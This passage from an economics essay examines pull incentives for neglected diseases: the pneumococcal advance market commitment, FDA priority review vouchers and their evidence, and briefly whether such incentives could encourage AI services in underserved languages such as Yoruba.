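The Act's incentives do much less for people who can't pay. Malaria qualifies as a rare disease because the threshold counts only patients in the United States, and Fermaglich and Miller list six initial approvals for it. A company that tests a malaria drug can claim the same tax credit as one that tests a drug for cystic fibrosis. But seven years of exclusive sales in the United States bring in very little, because few people there catch malaria, and the Act does nothing to help a clinic in Malawi buy the drug.

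## What advance market commitments achieved

A company that develops a drug for that clinic in Malawi needs a customer who can pay, and needs to know that the customer will still pay once the drug exists. An advance market commitment (AMC) is meant to provide both. Donors make a binding promise to top up the price of a product that poor countries can't yet get, provided it meets a set standard.

In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for the first large advance market commitment (AMC). They chose vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and was then killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. The economists Kremer, Levin and Snyder review this pilot in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). All three belonged to the expert group that helped design it.

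### Why a company builds too little

A vaccine maker spends much of its money before it sells a dose. Once the factory exists, the maker is better off accepting any price above the marginal cost of a dose than selling nothing. A donor with a limited budget and a public that wants cheap vaccines will push the price down towards that cost. A maker that expects this builds a small factory or none at all, which economists call a hold-up problem.

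Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, model the problem with one maker and one donor, who bargain after the maker has built its factory. Let *c* be the cost of producing a dose, and *k* the yearly cost of the factory space needed to make one more dose a year. It is worth adding that space if:

value of the dose to the donor > *c* + *k*

But the maker pays for all of the factory and gets only a share *b* of the gains from the eventual deal. It will add the space only if:

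value of the dose to the donor > *c* + *k* / *b*

If *c* and *k* are both $1, any dose valued at more than $2 is worth having. A maker that expects half the gains will build only for doses valued at more than $3, and one that expects a quarter will build only for those valued at more than $5.

Kremer and colleagues show that promising an extra payment on each dose until the fund runs out does not make a single maker build more capacity. At $3.50 a dose, a fund of $1.5 billion would cover about 429 million doses. A maker with capacity for 50 million doses a year would collect all of it in under nine years, and one with capacity for 100 million in just over four. If the unspent money earns interest for the fund, the maker loses nothing by waiting, so it has no reason to pay for the larger factory. Several rivals would have more reason to hurry, since each would want its doses paid for before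 the money ran out.

The expert group therefore recommended tying each maker's share of the fund to the supply it promised. If the target is 200 million doses a year, a maker that promises 50 million gets a quarter of the money. In the pilot, this came to $7.50 for each yearly dose promised. At 5% interest, $7.50 is worth about 38 cents a year, so the maker that expects half of the gains would build for doses worth about $2.60 or more, instead of $3 or more. With these invented costs, reaching the ideal of $2 would take a $4 billion fund.

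### The pneumococcal contract

Before any maker could receive money, the organizers wrote a standard that specified which strains of the bacterium a vaccine had to protect against and how the maker had to package it. Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, explains that an independent committee decided whether each vaccine met this standard. The World Health Organization also had to approve each vaccine. The World Bank held the donors' payments, which made it harder for a donor to back out.

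UNICEF, which buys vaccines on Gavi's behalf, then invited offers. A maker had to promise to supply a fixed number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each. Gavi paid most of this price and the countries paid the rest. In return for its promise, the maker got a share of the $1.5 billion, paid as an extra $3.50 a dose on roughly the first fifth of the doses it sold. The price cap also applied to later doses, so that countries wouldn't start using a vaccine and then face a much higher price.

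In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year. That was 15% of the target, so each was entitled to $225 million in top-ups. The table compares one company's revenue over ten years with and without the top-ups, for the same number of doses.

| | Top-ups | Total revenue | Average per dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC contract at $3.50 | $225 million | $1,275 million | $4.25 |
| $3.50 a dose, no top-ups | None | $1,050 million | $3.50 |
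| $2 a dose, no top-ups | None | $600 million | $2.00 |

The last row uses an alternative price that Kremer and colleagues analyze. Nobody knows what price Gavi would have paid without the AMC, or whether the companies would have supplied as many doses.

The timing of the payments also helped. A company that delivered 30 million doses from the start would have earned $210 million in each of the first two years instead of $105 million, so it would have recovered its investment sooner.

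The contract guaranteed a price but not a volume of sales. UNICEF was legally obliged to buy only a small part of the doses, and it needed doses only if countries asked for the vaccine. GSK and Pfizer later complained that Gavi and UNICEF had regularly overestimated demand in their forecasts. Both companies stored doses longer than planned and stopped relying on the forecasts.

### Doses, prices and lives

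Kremer and colleagues report that by early 2020, three suitable vaccines existed, more than 150 million children had received one, and the vaccines had saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Gavi has used the same figure more cautiously, as the number of deaths the pilot "can prevent".

The pneumococcal vaccine pilot ended in 2020. Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), the French version of an evaluation by the consultancy Dalberg, reports that by the end of that year UNICEF had bought 1.16 billion doses and 60 of the 73 eligible countries had introduced the vaccine. At three doses each, that is enough to fully vaccinate at most 387 million children, since some doses are wasted and some children miss their later ones. Yearly supply had risen from 3 million doses in 2010 to about 150 million, and manufacturers had reserved another 887 million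 doses for these countries up to 2029.

The AMC had by then paid out $1.31 billion, of which Pfizer received $698 million, GSK $540 million and the Serum Institute of India $75 million. Pfizer's price had fallen from $3.50 to $2.90 a dose and GSK's to $3.05. Serum, which joined only in 2020, charged $2. By comparison, Kremer and colleagues report that the US government was paying $137 a dose, and poorer countries in the Americas at least $12.

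Estimates of the deaths prevented depend on models of how many children would have caught the disease. Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), an earlier evaluation for Gavi, put the number at 230,000 to 290,000 up to 2015. It projected more than 3 million by 2030 if countries kept immunizing. The original hope was 7 million, but researchers had since lowered their estimates of how many children the disease kills.

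### What would have happened without the AMC

The vaccine prevented all these deaths, but some countries would have introduced it without an AMC, so the AMC's own effect must be smaller. To estimate that effect, Kremer and colleagues looked at the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea. Gavi paid for that vaccine over a similar period without an AMC.

They divided the share of children immunized in Gavi countries by the share worldwide, for each vaccine and for each year after it first came out. They then calculated:

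extra children = (ratio for pneumococcus − ratio for rotavirus) × worldwide pneumococcal coverage × infants in Gavi countries

Suppose that in one year the ratio is 0.8 for pneumococcus and 0.4 for rotavirus, worldwide coverage is 40%, and Gavi countries have 80 million infants. The formula gives 12.8 million extra children for that year. Kremer and colleagues used the real figures, added up the years to 2018, and got 67 million extra children. Each child needs three doses, and earlier research implied that a dose saves about 0.063 years of healthy life, so the total gain was more than 12 million years of healthy life.

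They chose rotavirus because the alternatives were less suitable. Of the six vaccine programs Gavi was running around that time, three involved older vaccines, and many rich countries didn't use the yellow fever vaccine. The HPV vaccine, which prevents cervical cancer, goes to older children, who are harder to reach.

But the comparison probably exaggerates the AMC's effect. Rotavirus vaccine was in short supply, and people Dalberg interviewed said this led some countries to introduce the pneumococcal vaccine first. The shortage therefore sped up the pneumococcal vaccine's rollout as well as slowing the rotavirus vaccine's. Kremer and colleagues see the shortage as a sign that manufacturers expand production more slowly without an AMC, which may also be true.

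Other comparisons support this. More than half of the 73 countries introduced the pneumococcal vaccine within four years. Reaching that share took seven years for the vaccine against Hib, another cause of meningitis, and eight for the rotavirus vaccine.

Boston Consulting Group warned against giving the AMC all the credit. The World Health Organization had recommended the vaccine in 2007, and campaigns had already made governments aware of how many children the disease killed. Gavi had also spent $1.18 billion of its ordinary budget on the vaccine by 2015, more than the $851 million the AMC had paid out. According to the later evaluation, Gavi decided to offer the vaccine in 2006, before the AMC existed, and officials in recipient countries had barely heard of the AMC. They cited the severity of the disease, Gavi's encouragement and the availability of doses, but only the availability owed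 much to the AMC.

Kremer and colleagues accept that without a valid counterfactual, they can't show that the AMC was good value. But they argue that the vaccine is so cheap, at about $83 per healthy year gained at the initial prices, that the AMC would be justified by even a small chance that it sped up the vaccine.

As a rough check using their own figures, the table adds the $1.31 billion in top-ups to the cost of buying and giving the extra doses, at an assumed $4.50 per dose.

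| Share of the 67 million due to the AMC | Extra children | Cost per healthy year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 67 million | $175 |
| A fifth | 13 million | $590 |
| A tenth | 7 million | $1,110 |

The World Health Organization has called a treatment highly cost-effective if a healthy year costs less than a country's yearly income per person, which averaged $1,638 in Gavi countries in 2009. The AMC passes that test even in the last row. The test is lenient, though, because in all three cases a donor who could buy a healthy year elsewhere for $150 would have done better to spend the money there.

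Three independent reviewers also examined the study for The Unjournal, which publishes signed reviews of research. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Reinstein, 2023) brings their reviews together. Dan Tortorice wanted estimates based on other counterfactuals. Joel Tan tried three other diseases in place of rotavirus and found that coverage was even lower, so the rotavirus comparison was, if anything, cautious. But he thought the estimated gain in healthy years might be too high, since pneumococcal disease had been declining in poor countries for two decades before the AMC. Kremer and colleagues agreed that readers should treat the estimate with caution, and pointed out that it excludes any benefit from developing the vaccine sooner.

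On the evidence so far, the AMC probably helped poor countries get a good vaccine several years earlier than usual. No one knows how many of the 67 million children were vaccinated because of it.

### Who got the money

Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, is the pilot's best-known critic. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) objects that 82% of the fund went to Pfizer and GSK, two large companies that already had vaccines. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, but poor countries lacked it because of its price.

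This is a good argument against calling the AMC a success for research, but a weaker one against paying for factories. A company with a finished vaccine may still have no reason to make enough of it for customers who pay a fortieth of the American price. GSK told Dalberg that the AMC gave it the confidence to invest $400 million in production, and Pfizer has reported investing more than $100 million. Both had planned some of this expansion before the AMC began, so it isn't clear how much of it resulted from the top-ups. But one of the two companies developed a four-dose vial, which is cheaper and takes up less refrigerator space, and didn't think it would have done so without the AMC.

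MSF also argues that the price was too high. The donors had little information about what the vaccine cost to make, and Pfizer and GSK lowered their prices by only about 15% in ten years. Kremer and colleagues partly agree. Both companies stayed in the program at around $3, although one probably had much higher costs, so at least one would probably have accepted less from the start.

They defend the $3.50 price by arguing that offering too little would have been the worse mistake. A price of $2 would have saved $1.50 a dose, which is worth 0.003 healthy years if donors could buy a healthy year elsewhere for $500. But if the companies refused to take part, each dose not given would lose about 0.056 healthy years, even after donors spent the money elsewhere. At $500 a healthy year, the lower offer is better only if the risk of refusal is below about 5%. At $150, it is better at any risk up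 to 25%, and the case for paying $3.50 is much less clear.

The pilot also did little to encourage price competition, as Gavi acknowledges. A maker's total top-up depended on how many doses it promised, not on its price. When Serum offered doses at $2 each, it received a top-up of $5 on each early dose instead of $3.50, so the money arrived faster, but the total was still $75 million.

Between 2012 and 2014, the program was short of up to 29 million doses, which delayed the vaccine in 23 countries. MSF's most serious charge is that, by its estimate, 26 million children were born without access to the vaccine as a result. MSF blames Pfizer and GSK for building only as much capacity as their contracts required.

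Boston Consulting Group explains the shortage differently. UNICEF bought less than the forecast demand in the early rounds to keep part of the fund for a third maker that would bring prices down, so Pfizer and GSK expanded less than they might have. The third maker, Serum, arrived about five years later than planned. MSF wanted more of the money to go to makers in developing countries, but saving money for one of them contributed to the shortage. Serum's lower price may still make the decision look sensible in the long run.

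### Products that are nearly ready and products that don't exist

Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster originally proposed AMCs for vaccines that did not yet exist, such as one against malaria. Kremer and colleagues treat encouraging the invention of a vaccine as a very different task from increasing the supply of one that is nearly ready.

A reward for invention has to be much larger. A company that spends $300 million developing a vaccine with a 20% chance of success would need to expect more than $1.5 billion in profit if it succeeded, and $1.5 billion was the size of the whole pneumococcal fund. If the donors also reserved half of the money for later makers to encourage competition, the fund would have to be twice that size. Kremer and Glennerster therefore wanted to concentrate the reward on the first successful vaccine and rely on the price cap to keep it affordable.

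The usual argument for paying only for results is that, before a product exists, researchers may know their chances of success much better than donors do. When a vaccine is nearly ready, donors can learn from published trials how well it works, but the company still knows better than they do what it costs to make.

The product standard is harder to write as well. A vaccine might meet every written requirement and still cause a fever that puts parents off, or need colder storage than village clinics can provide. Requiring a small payment from each country protects donors against this, because a government that doesn't want the vaccine won't pay even a few cents for it, and then the donors pay nothing. Kremer and colleagues give the example of malaria. If scientists wiped out the mosquitoes that carry it, even an excellent malaria vaccine would be useless, and donors wouldn't have to buy it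 under an AMC that required such a payment.

When a vaccine is nearly ready, requiring countries to pay mostly discourages them from joining. The standard payment in the pilot was 20 cents a dose. Kremer and colleagues calculate that abolishing it would have been worthwhile if the number of children immunized had risen by 5%, even if donors had very good alternative uses for the money. India didn't start using the vaccine until 2017, and then only in five states. Its full participation would have increased the number of children immunized by about 53%, so a one-in-eleven chance of persuading it to join would have justified free doses for everyone.

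The pilot provided almost no evidence about whether AMCs encourage invention. GSK's vaccine came on the market in 2009 and Pfizer's in 2010, just as the first contracts began. All five makers that Dalberg interviewed said the AMC hadn't noticeably sped up their research. Serum spent eight or nine years on clinical trials and also had a grant from the Gates Foundation, so its vaccine isn't clear evidence for pull incentives either. Boston Consulting Group thought the pilot showed the limits of using a future reward to speed up the development of a complicated product, but accepted that it wasn't a true test of this.

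The pneumococcal vaccine market made it difficult to test whether an AMC encourages companies to invent vaccines. Gavi's 73 countries account for only about 10% of worldwide revenue from pneumococcal vaccines, so companies already had a far larger reward for inventing one from sales elsewhere. An AMC would matter more to researchers working on a disease that rich people don't get, but donors haven't yet tried a large one for such a disease.

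Kremer and colleagues suspect that political pressures favor products that are nearly ready. A company with an almost finished vaccine has a strong reason to lobby for an AMC, whereas a laboratory with an early idea doesn't. Politicians also prefer a success they can announce while still in office. One suggestion is to launch several AMCs together, so that the quicker ones help maintain support for the slower ones.

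### Covid vaccines and carbon removal

Governments made similar promises during the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States agreed to pay Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators authorized the vaccine. Gavi set up an AMC as part of COVAX, the international program that bought Covid vaccines for poorer countries. The pneumococcal donors gave some of their leftover money to this new AMC. COVAX made its offers to individual companies, whereas the pneumococcal AMC was open to any maker that met the standard. The World Health Organization also decided which country got which vaccine, so countries' choices did not test the product.

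Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025) reviewed the pneumococcal pilot and the American program in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*. They see strong promise in AMCs but think governments need to combine them with other measures. The pandemic is a poor guide to how AMCs work for low-revenue groups, because rich countries were desperate for the same vaccines and would have paid far more.

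The largest AMC outside medicine is for removing carbon dioxide from the air. In 2022 the payments company Stripe, together with Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey, promised to spend $925 million on it by 2030 through an organization called Frontier. As with an undeveloped vaccine, the technology is expensive and unproven, and few customers want to buy it at today's prices. Frontier gives some start-ups small payments in advance and offers more developed companies larger contracts that pay on delivery.

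In the first of these larger contracts, signed in 2023, Frontier's members agreed to pay Charm Industrial $53 million to remove 112,000 tons of carbon dioxide by 2030. Charm turns plant waste into oil and pumps it underground. Frontier has since signed contracts with companies that use various other methods, but by the end of 2025 its suppliers had delivered only a small part of what they had sold.

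Frontier is looking for methods that could eventually cost less than $100 a ton, but Charm's contract works out to about $473 a ton. At that price, the original $925 million would remove about 2 million tons, roughly what the world emits in half an hour.

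## What priority review vouchers achieved

An advance market commitment needs donors who will pledge large sums for years. In 2007 the US Congress tried a reward for tropical disease drugs that requires no public spending. A company that wins approval for an eligible drug receives a priority review voucher (PRV), which entitles it to faster review of any other drug, including one for a disease common in rich countries.

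### How a voucher works

The FDA normally aims to review a new drug within ten months, or within six if the drug would significantly improve treatment of a serious condition or if the company redeems a voucher. The standard of evidence is the same either way. GAO's *FDA's Priority Review Voucher Programs* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, explains that Congress extended the vouchers to drugs for rare childhood diseases in 2012 and to drugs against threats such as biological or nuclear attacks in 2016.

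To earn a voucher, a drug must itself qualify for priority review, and it can't consist only of ingredients that the FDA has approved before. The company can use the voucher or sell it, and since 2014 buyers have been able to resell it any number of times.

The FDA charges voucher users an extra fee, which Ridley (2017) put at $2.7 million in *Priorities for the Priority Review Voucher*. Ridley, an economist who helped invent the voucher, notes that the FDA can't easily hire new reviewers each time someone uses one. Other work may therefore be delayed, and the delay doesn't appear in any budget. Matt Clancy, an economist interviewed by Gosnell and colleagues, recalled a government colleague's view that the voucher's only merit was that it hid the cost.

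### What four months are worth

Ridley lists three ways a company gains from earlier approval. It receives its income sooner, it sells the drug for longer before the patent expires, and it may get ahead of a competitor.

Suppose a new drug's future profits are worth $3 billion on the day it goes on sale. At a discount rate of 10% a year, launching four months sooner is worth about $94 million. The company also gets four more months of sales before generics arrive. If those months are 12 years away and the drug is then earning $600 million a year, they bring in $200 million, worth about $64 million today. The total is about $158 million, even if the company has no competitor to beat.

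Gilead paid $290 million for a voucher in 2016 and used it for Biktarvy, an HIV drug. Gosnell and colleagues calculate that four months of Biktarvy sales were worth about $3.5 billion in 2022. Sales on that scale help explain why Gilead was willing to pay, although the voucher earned it less than that, because a drug sells far less when it is new and any extra months at the end of its patent are years away.

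A voucher speeds up the FDA's decision without making approval more likely. Novartis used the first voucher on an application for the drug canakinumab, and the FDA rejected the application. If the company in the example thought its drug had a 15% chance of rejection, the voucher would be worth about $134 million to it instead of $158 million.

Large companies often prefer to keep their vouchers. Ridley told Pharmaceutical Technology that a company that sold its voucher would owe tax and might appear to have few promising drugs. Small companies and nonprofits usually sell theirs because they seldom have a potential best-seller whose review they could speed up.

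### More vouchers, lower prices

Only a few drugs each year are valuable enough to justify buying a voucher, and some of those qualify for a fast review anyway. Suppose four companies have suitable drugs, and a faster review is worth $350 million, $200 million, $120 million and $80 million to them. If one voucher is for sale, the highest bidder has to pay at least $200 million to outbid the next company. With two for sale, the price could fall to $120 million, and with three, to $80 million. A new voucher therefore reduces the reward for everyone else trying to earn one.

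Prices have broadly followed this pattern.

| Period | Reported prices |
|---|---|
| 2014 | $67.5 million and $125 million |
| 2015 | Up to $350 million |
| 2017 | $125 million to $150 million |
| Late 2010s | About $100 million |
| August 2024 to May 2025 | $150 million to $158 million |
| 2026 | $190 million to $200 million |

RAPS's *As transparency on priority review vouchers fades* notes that researchers had expected the fall in voucher prices after 2015 because more vouchers were coming onto the market. By September 2019 the FDA had awarded 31, mostly for rare childhood diseases, so extending the program to those diseases in 2012 had made the reward for tropical diseases smaller.

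Voucher prices later rose as two of the three programs lapsed. The program for attacks and other emergencies expired in October 2023 and the one for childhood diseases in December 2024, according to FDA Law Blog's *Can the tropical PRV have its moment again* (2025). Lachman Consultants' *Priority review vouchers a hot commodity* (2025) reports that several sellers received $150 million or slightly more around that time. Jazz Pharmaceuticals then sold a voucher for $200 million, according to Lachman Consultants' *Bazinga another priority review voucher sold for 200 million* (2026).

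Voucher prices have stayed high since Congress renewed the childhood program in February 2026. Egetis Therapeutics received a voucher that September and agreed to sell it for $190 million. About half of the net proceeds will go to the former owners of a company called RTTI, so a firm that earns a voucher may not keep all the money from selling it.

### Did companies develop more tropical drugs?

The most careful study of this question, *The Impact of the Priority Review Voucher on Research and Development* (Aerts, Barrenho and colleagues, 2022), covers 13,803 mid-stage and late-stage clinical trials that began between 2005 and 2019. A drug can earn a tropical voucher only if its developer has registered the trials in the main US registry, so the program should have increased registrations there more than in other countries' registries.

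Aerts and colleagues therefore combined three comparisons, a method called a triple difference. They compared trials before and after a disease became eligible, eligible diseases with four that could never qualify (heart disease, diabetes, lung cancer and stroke), and the US registry with the others. Suppose yearly trials in the US registry rise by 10 for a tropical disease and by 6 for heart disease, a difference of 4. If the difference in the other registries is 3, the estimated effect of the voucher is one additional trial a year.

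The estimate was 0.41 additional trials a year per disease in each registry, with a standard error of 0.40, so it could easily be chance. Aerts and colleagues also found no delayed effect up to 11 years later. But the margin of error allows for an effect almost three times as large, so the study is better evidence against a big response than against a small one. It also had only two years of data from before the program began, and tropical infections and chronic diseases may attract research for very different reasons.

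Kerr, Henry and Miller (2018) were more positive in *Is the priority review voucher program stimulating new drug development*. All three worked at the FDA, which runs the program. They used a commercial database that also includes laboratory work done before any trial. For tropical diseases with more than 10 million cases a year, developers started an average of 21 projects a year from 2000 to 2006 and 53 a year from 2007 to 2016. For less common tropical diseases, the average rose from 2 to 12.

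Research on other infectious diseases also increased in 2007. Kerr and colleagues compared the two groups and found a statistically significant extra rise for tropical diseases, mainly the less common ones. They saw jumps in 2009, when the FDA awarded the first voucher, and in 2016, after some vouchers had sold for hundreds of millions of dollars. But they couldn't explain another jump in 2013, and they weren't fully confident in their statistical model. Money from foundations may also have contributed. Of the 523 projects started since the program began, 85% had failed or not yet reached human trials.

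Jain, Hwang and Franklin (2017), in *Association of the Priority Review Voucher With Neglected Tropical Disease Drug*, looked at the point between these two stages, when a new product enters its first trial in people. Gosnell and colleagues report that 32 of the 1,704 products that entered such trials between 2000 and 2007 were for neglected tropical diseases (1.9%), compared with 34 of 2,302 between 2008 and 2014 (1.5%). The share fell, but the number of neglected-disease products per year rose, since the second period is a year shorter.

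| | 2000–2007 | 2008–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical disease products per year | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| All products per year | 213 | 329 |
| Tropical share | 1.9% | 1.5% |

A boom in cancer research, for example, would lower the tropical share even if the voucher worked. With only 66 tropical products, the fall could also be due to chance. But a large effect is unlikely, since research on tropical diseases grew more slowly than research in general.

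These results could all be correct if vouchers encouraged companies to start cheap laboratory projects but seldom persuaded them to fund expensive trials. Gosnell and colleagues conclude that a large, consistent effect is unlikely but a small one is possible, which seems right.

The size of the reward makes a small effect plausible. Aerts and colleagues cite an estimate that 11.8% of drugs entering trials eventually win approval. At that rate, a voucher that sells for $100 million is worth about $12 million to a company starting trials, and less after allowing for the years of waiting. It is worth about $60 million to a company whose drug has a 60% chance of approval. A voucher is therefore much more likely to persuade a company to finish developing a drug than to start.

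All seven companies that GAO consulted said the voucher was a factor in their decisions, and one called it pivotal for a particular drug. But this was a small selection of companies that had earned, bought or used vouchers, so they had an interest in keeping the program.

### Vouchers for old drugs

A drug can be new to the FDA after decades of use elsewhere. *Priority without progress* (Goh, Outterson and Kesselheim, 2026) reviewed all 14 products that earned tropical disease vouchers between 2007 and 2024. The FDA approved them a median of 8.7 years after their first approval or use in a country where the disease is common (the paper's results section gives 9.7). It approved benznidazole, a treatment for Chagas disease, in 2017, although the drug had been on sale in Latin America since the 1970s.

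The median mostly reflects the age of seven of the 14 products, because the other seven had no clear record of earlier use in an affected country. But some of the products that were new to affected countries weren't very innovative either. Vaxchora, a cholera vaccine, was a new version of one sold in Europe in the 1990s. Its maker, PaxVax, specialized in vaccines for Western travelers and sold Gilead the $290 million voucher. Other cholera vaccines were already in use around the world.

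The voucher for miltefosine is the best-known example of one that did little for patients. Miltefosine treats leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease whose most severe form is often fatal without treatment. A World Health Organization program and Asta Medica developed the drug for this use in the 1990s, and India approved it in 2002. *Antiparasitic Drugs in the United States* reports that the Canadian company Paladin Labs bought the rights in 2008 for $8.5 million and spent roughly $10 million seeking FDA approval.

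The approval came in March 2014. By then the rights belonged to Knight Therapeutics, a new company led by Paladin's chief executive. Knight sold the voucher to Gilead for $125 million, nearly seven times what Paladin had spent on the rights and the application. Gosnell and colleagues think all of the money probably went to Knight's shareholders.

Patients still had trouble getting the drug. Goh and colleagues describe frequent shortages, minimum orders of up to 200,000 capsules, and registrations that lapsed in parts of Africa and Latin America. A course cost about $48,000 wholesale in the United States. *The global procurement landscape of leishmaniasis medicines* found that the drug's price was three times what the original partners had agreed, and that no other manufacturer offered a quality-assured generic.

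Ridley told Gosnell and colleagues that miltefosine was the only case he could think of in which most of the money went to the company rather than to patients. He accepts that the program should have excluded old drugs from the start, but believes that companies have now used up most of the opportunities to get vouchers for them.

### Drugs that the voucher helped

Bedaquiline, a treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis, is much better evidence for the program. After mid-stage trials, some people at its developer, Janssen, wanted to drop it and spend the money on more profitable drugs. The drug's supporters could point to the value of a voucher, and Janssen continued developing it. The FDA approved bedaquiline in 2012. Janssen's public health unit then sold the voucher to another part of the company and used the proceeds to expand its work.

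Gosnell and colleagues take this account from an article by Ridley and others, who relied on an unnamed source at Janssen. Bedaquiline also had support from the TB Alliance, a nonprofit, and from public and charitable funders, so Janssen might have finished developing it anyway. But the account is consistent with the arithmetic of vouchers, which are worth most when a drug is already well advanced.

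According to Johnson & Johnson, Janssen's parent company, patients in more than 150 countries have received about 800,000 courses of bedaquiline. The voucher didn't make the drug affordable, and two medical charities complained about its price in poor countries. In 2023, more than a decade after the FDA approved bedaquiline, an international buyer of tuberculosis drugs negotiated a lower price. Gosnell and colleagues expected the lower price to increase the buyer's yearly shipments almost fivefold.

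The history of moxidectin, a treatment for river blindness, shows how much investors' willingness to fund a drug depends on the voucher's price. In 2011, a pharmaceutical company stopped developing the drug for people. A nonprofit, Medicines Development for Global Health, took it over and raised $13 million from an investment fund, which invested because the drug could earn a voucher. The FDA approved moxidectin in 2018, and the nonprofit sold its voucher the next year for an undisclosed amount. Ridley says the investors had expected vouchers to sell for $200 million and wouldn't make the same investment again.

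Voucher prices were around $100 million then, so investors might be more willing now. But approval didn't bring moxidectin to patients quickly. The World Health Organization required more trials before it would endorse the drug, and part of the voucher money went towards them. By 2023 the nonprofit had not shipped any moxidectin.

### Paying for access

A company earns a priority review voucher when the FDA approves its drug, even if no patient in a poor country ever receives the drug. The pneumococcal AMC, by contrast, paid makers only for doses they supplied. Olliaro and Torreele (2024) argue in *The priority review voucher* that awarding vouchers without requiring companies to supply the drug is why the program has mostly failed people with neglected diseases, and they advise other countries against copying it.

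The reward is also the same however much good the drug could do. Coartem, which treats malaria, and fexinidazole, which treats sleeping sickness, each earned one voucher. Gosnell and colleagues estimate that the world loses about 37 million years of healthy life each year to the kind of malaria Coartem treats, and about 37,000 to the sleeping sickness fexinidazole treats.

Ridley wants Congress to require an access plan, in which the company sets out how the drug will reach patients, and so do Aerts and colleagues. Ridley expects such a plan to help staff who care about global health argue their case inside the company, and to let outsiders criticize the company if it breaks its promises. That pressure might work on a famous company such as Johnson & Johnson, but probably less well on a small firm that has already sold its voucher and paid its shareholders.

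Goh and colleagues would prefer to repeal the tropical program. If Congress keeps it, they suggest tying the voucher to firmer commitments, such as registering the drug in affected countries and selling it at an affordable price. They would also exclude drugs with a long history of use abroad. Clancy wondered whether a company should have to treat a certain number of people before it receives anything.

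Clancy's idea would prevent another miltefosine, but would delay the reward and make it less certain. If reaching the target took three years, a $190 million voucher would be worth about $143 million on the day of approval, at the 10% discount rate used earlier. In the meantime, a small nonprofit would have to find money to manufacture and distribute the drug. Ridley suggests that the voucher could pay for development, and an AMC or similar funding could pay for access.

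### Rare childhood diseases

Most vouchers have gone to companies that developed drugs for rare childhood diseases. Fierce Pharma's *FDA's rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill* reports 63 of these vouchers for 47 diseases. Companies can usually charge high prices for these drugs and obtain orphan exclusivity, so the voucher adds to other rewards.

Hwang, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *Impact Of The Priority Review Voucher Program On Drug Development*, compared drugs for rare childhood diseases with drugs for rare adult diseases, which qualify for orphan benefits but not for this voucher. They found no change in the rate at which new childhood drugs started or completed trials, but after the program began, these drugs became more likely to move from first trials to mid-stage ones. Brennan (2019), in *Rare Pediatric PRV Program Not Linked to Uptick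 in New Drugs*, adds that the researchers didn't find the same improvement at later stages.

Companies may therefore have pushed ahead with drugs they already had, much as Yin found in the early years of the Orphan Drug Act. That could still help children if it brings them a good treatment sooner. But the voucher doesn't seem to have led companies to take up diseases they would otherwise have ignored.

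The childhood program lapsed on December 20, 2024, when Congress failed to renew it. The FDA could still award vouchers for drugs it had designated as treatments for rare childhood diseases by that date, so companies with new projects faced the most uncertainty. In December 2025, the House voted to bring the program back, but the bill stalled in the Senate. Congress then renewed the program in a government funding bill, which President Trump signed on February 3, 2026.

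The program now runs until September 30, 2029. The law also requires GAO to report on whether the vouchers lead to new treatments, according to Akin's *Congress Rallies to Extend Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program*. GAO has up to five years, so the report could arrive as late as February 2031, 16 months after the program is due to expire, and Congress may have to decide on another renewal before seeing it.

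### National priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA announced another kind of voucher, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. A company receives it for a particular drug that the FDA considers important to the country and, unlike with a priority review voucher, can't sell it or use it for another drug. The FDA aims to review the drug in one or two months. It has given vouchers for 22 drugs and approved 12 of those drugs, including a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy.

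Critics say the FDA Commissioner's National Priority Voucher program may have favored companies that met President Trump's demands, such as lowering prices. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the FDA had shelved the program (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). The US health department disputes this and says the pilot is continuing, although the FDA has awarded no new vouchers since its commissioner left in May.

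A national priority voucher gives a company little reason to develop a drug for people who can't pay. Selling such a drug eight months earlier brings in hardly any money, and the company can't transfer the faster review to a drug that would earn more.

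## Whether these incentives would work for AI

The medical incentives depend on features of the drug market that AI mostly lacks. No company can sell a new drug in the United States without the FDA's approval, and a treatment for cystic fibrosis is a separate product that may stay in use for decades. By contrast, a company doesn't need permission to offer a chatbot in Yoruba. The model behind the chatbot also serves speakers of many other languages, and the company will probably replace that model within a year or two.

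### A sole right to serve a language

If a government copied orphan exclusivity directly, the first company to reach a set standard in Yoruba would be the only one allowed to serve Yoruba speakers for seven years. The government would have to stop every other chatbot from answering in Yoruba, including the many that already do. With drugs, by contrast, exclusivity rarely takes a treatment away from patients, because it blocks only other versions of the same drug, and companies can still sell different drugs for the same disease.

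Suppose three companies each have 2 million users who speak a particular language, and each company earns a margin of $2 a year per user. As in the earlier break-even example, an improvement costing $2 million would bring one of these companies only $40,000 a year. If the improvement also gave the company the exclusive right to serve these speakers, it could take over its rivals' 4 million users and earn up to $8 million more a year. The company would then make the improvement, but almost all of its reward would come from people who had lost the chatbot they preferred. An exclusive right would also have no financial value if the speakers brought in no revenue.

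A government could instead give exclusive rights over data, so that whoever records Yoruba speech decides who may train on the recordings. Other companies could still offer Yoruba. But sharing recordings costs nothing. In the earlier example, they were worth $1 million to each of three companies, so an owner who licensed them to only one would waste $2 million of value.

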